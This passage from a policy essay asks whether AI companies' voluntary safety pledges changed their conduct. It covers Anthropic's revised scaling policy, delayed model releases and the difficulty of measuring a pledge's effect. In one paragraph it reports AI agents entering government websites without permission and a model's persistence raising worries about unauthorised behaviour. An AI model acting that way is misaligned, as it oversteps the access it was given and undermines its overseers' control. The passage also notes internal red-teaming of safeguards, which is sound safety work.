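Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. The difficulty is real, but Anthropic already faced it in 2023, when it first published the policy. Williams and Freund add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

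Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Karnofsky had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he posted the day the new version came out, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding. One reader commented on the LessWrong version that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

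The text supports both sides to some extent. The promise was always conditional, as anyone who read its footnote knew, but most people would have remembered it without the condition. In the first version, the footnote allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, also allowed them when a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

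Gallagher also criticizes Anthropic's response to California's SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and the legal document attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked only the legal document would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it commits the company to so little.

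### Is revising openly better than failing quietly?

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision, but they came to think it was the best of Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it came due. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to continue anyway, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which it chose, was to drop the promise and explain why.

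People who rely on a safety policy are clearly better off when a company revises it openly than when it quietly ignores it. Regulators and customers who know that a protection is gone can look for another instead of continuing to believe in it. Anthropic has also published marked-up comparisons of later versions of its policy, which make the changes easy to find. It had released four more versions by July 2026.

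Being open about withdrawing a promise does much less to preserve the value of the original promise. A promise to stop matters only when the company would otherwise continue. If the company can withdraw the promise just before it would have to act against its own interests, outsiders should never have relied on it in the cases they cared about most. They also have to ask whether the new promises are any firmer.

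Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success and had expected to meet the goal, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if meeting a goal put a release at risk.

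Many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own without adopting the new reports.

### Practices that lasted and releases that waited

Anyone who argues that compliance was hollow has to explain why some practices spread so widely. The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks rose from one to twelve in eighteen months, and all twelve still had one a year later. The number of developers whose models the US government tests before release also rose, from two in 2024 to five in May 2026, although official pressure partly explains that increase.

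By its own account, at least one company also changed its products because of a written commitment. To meet the standard it had set for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025, though it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. Some competitors later introduced similar filters. This is the best evidence against decoupling, because the policy led engineers to build the filters and the company kept them when it dropped other promises.

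Delayed releases are more visible but harder to trace to a pledge. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without permission. It resumed training on 1 October.

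OpenAI's head of safety systems referred to the company's own standards, and the announcement came the day before the White House lunch. OpenAI might have delayed the model because of its framework, the summer's incidents, or the embarrassment of releasing it that week. Whatever the reason, it gave up a planned release, which is more than hollow compliance would require.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. CNN's report, Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of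 advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Nine months after it stopped promising to pause, Anthropic delayed this model. So dropping the written promise didn't mean the company would never slow down. Amodei still rejected a general halt to AI development. His essay called for laws that would bind his competitors too and block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

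The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after listing. A one-day rise can have many causes, but if investors don't punish a delay of this length, fear of their reaction is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise to slow down. Investors could react differently to a delay long enough to lose customers to a rival.

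### What is missing without a comparison group

Some of these practices are older than the pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have caused them. Amodei says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. The delay came before the White House asked anyone to sign.

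To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers need to know what companies did before they signed and what similar companies did without signing. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024, so their scores can't show whether the companies improved after signing. If Forum members would have scored 60 per cent before signing and the other companies 20, the members gained about 14 points and the others about 21, and the pledge might have done most for the companies that now score lowest. If the two groups had already scored 74 and 41, neither improved.

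Companies that didn't sign are a poor comparison for those that did. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, but they also work under different laws and have different customers. Nearly every large American developer signed both pledges, so, as with INPO, there are hardly any similar companies to compare with the signers.

Apple might have been a useful comparison, because it joined the White House commitments a year after the first companies did. Researchers could compare what it published during that year with what the signatories published, and then see how its publications changed once it signed. But one company can't support much of a conclusion, and Apple's business is unlike that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

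The September 2026 accord offers another chance to record which safety controls each company already had. The auditors that its six signatories are due to hire by 31 December could begin with this. Someone would also have to do the same at Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign.
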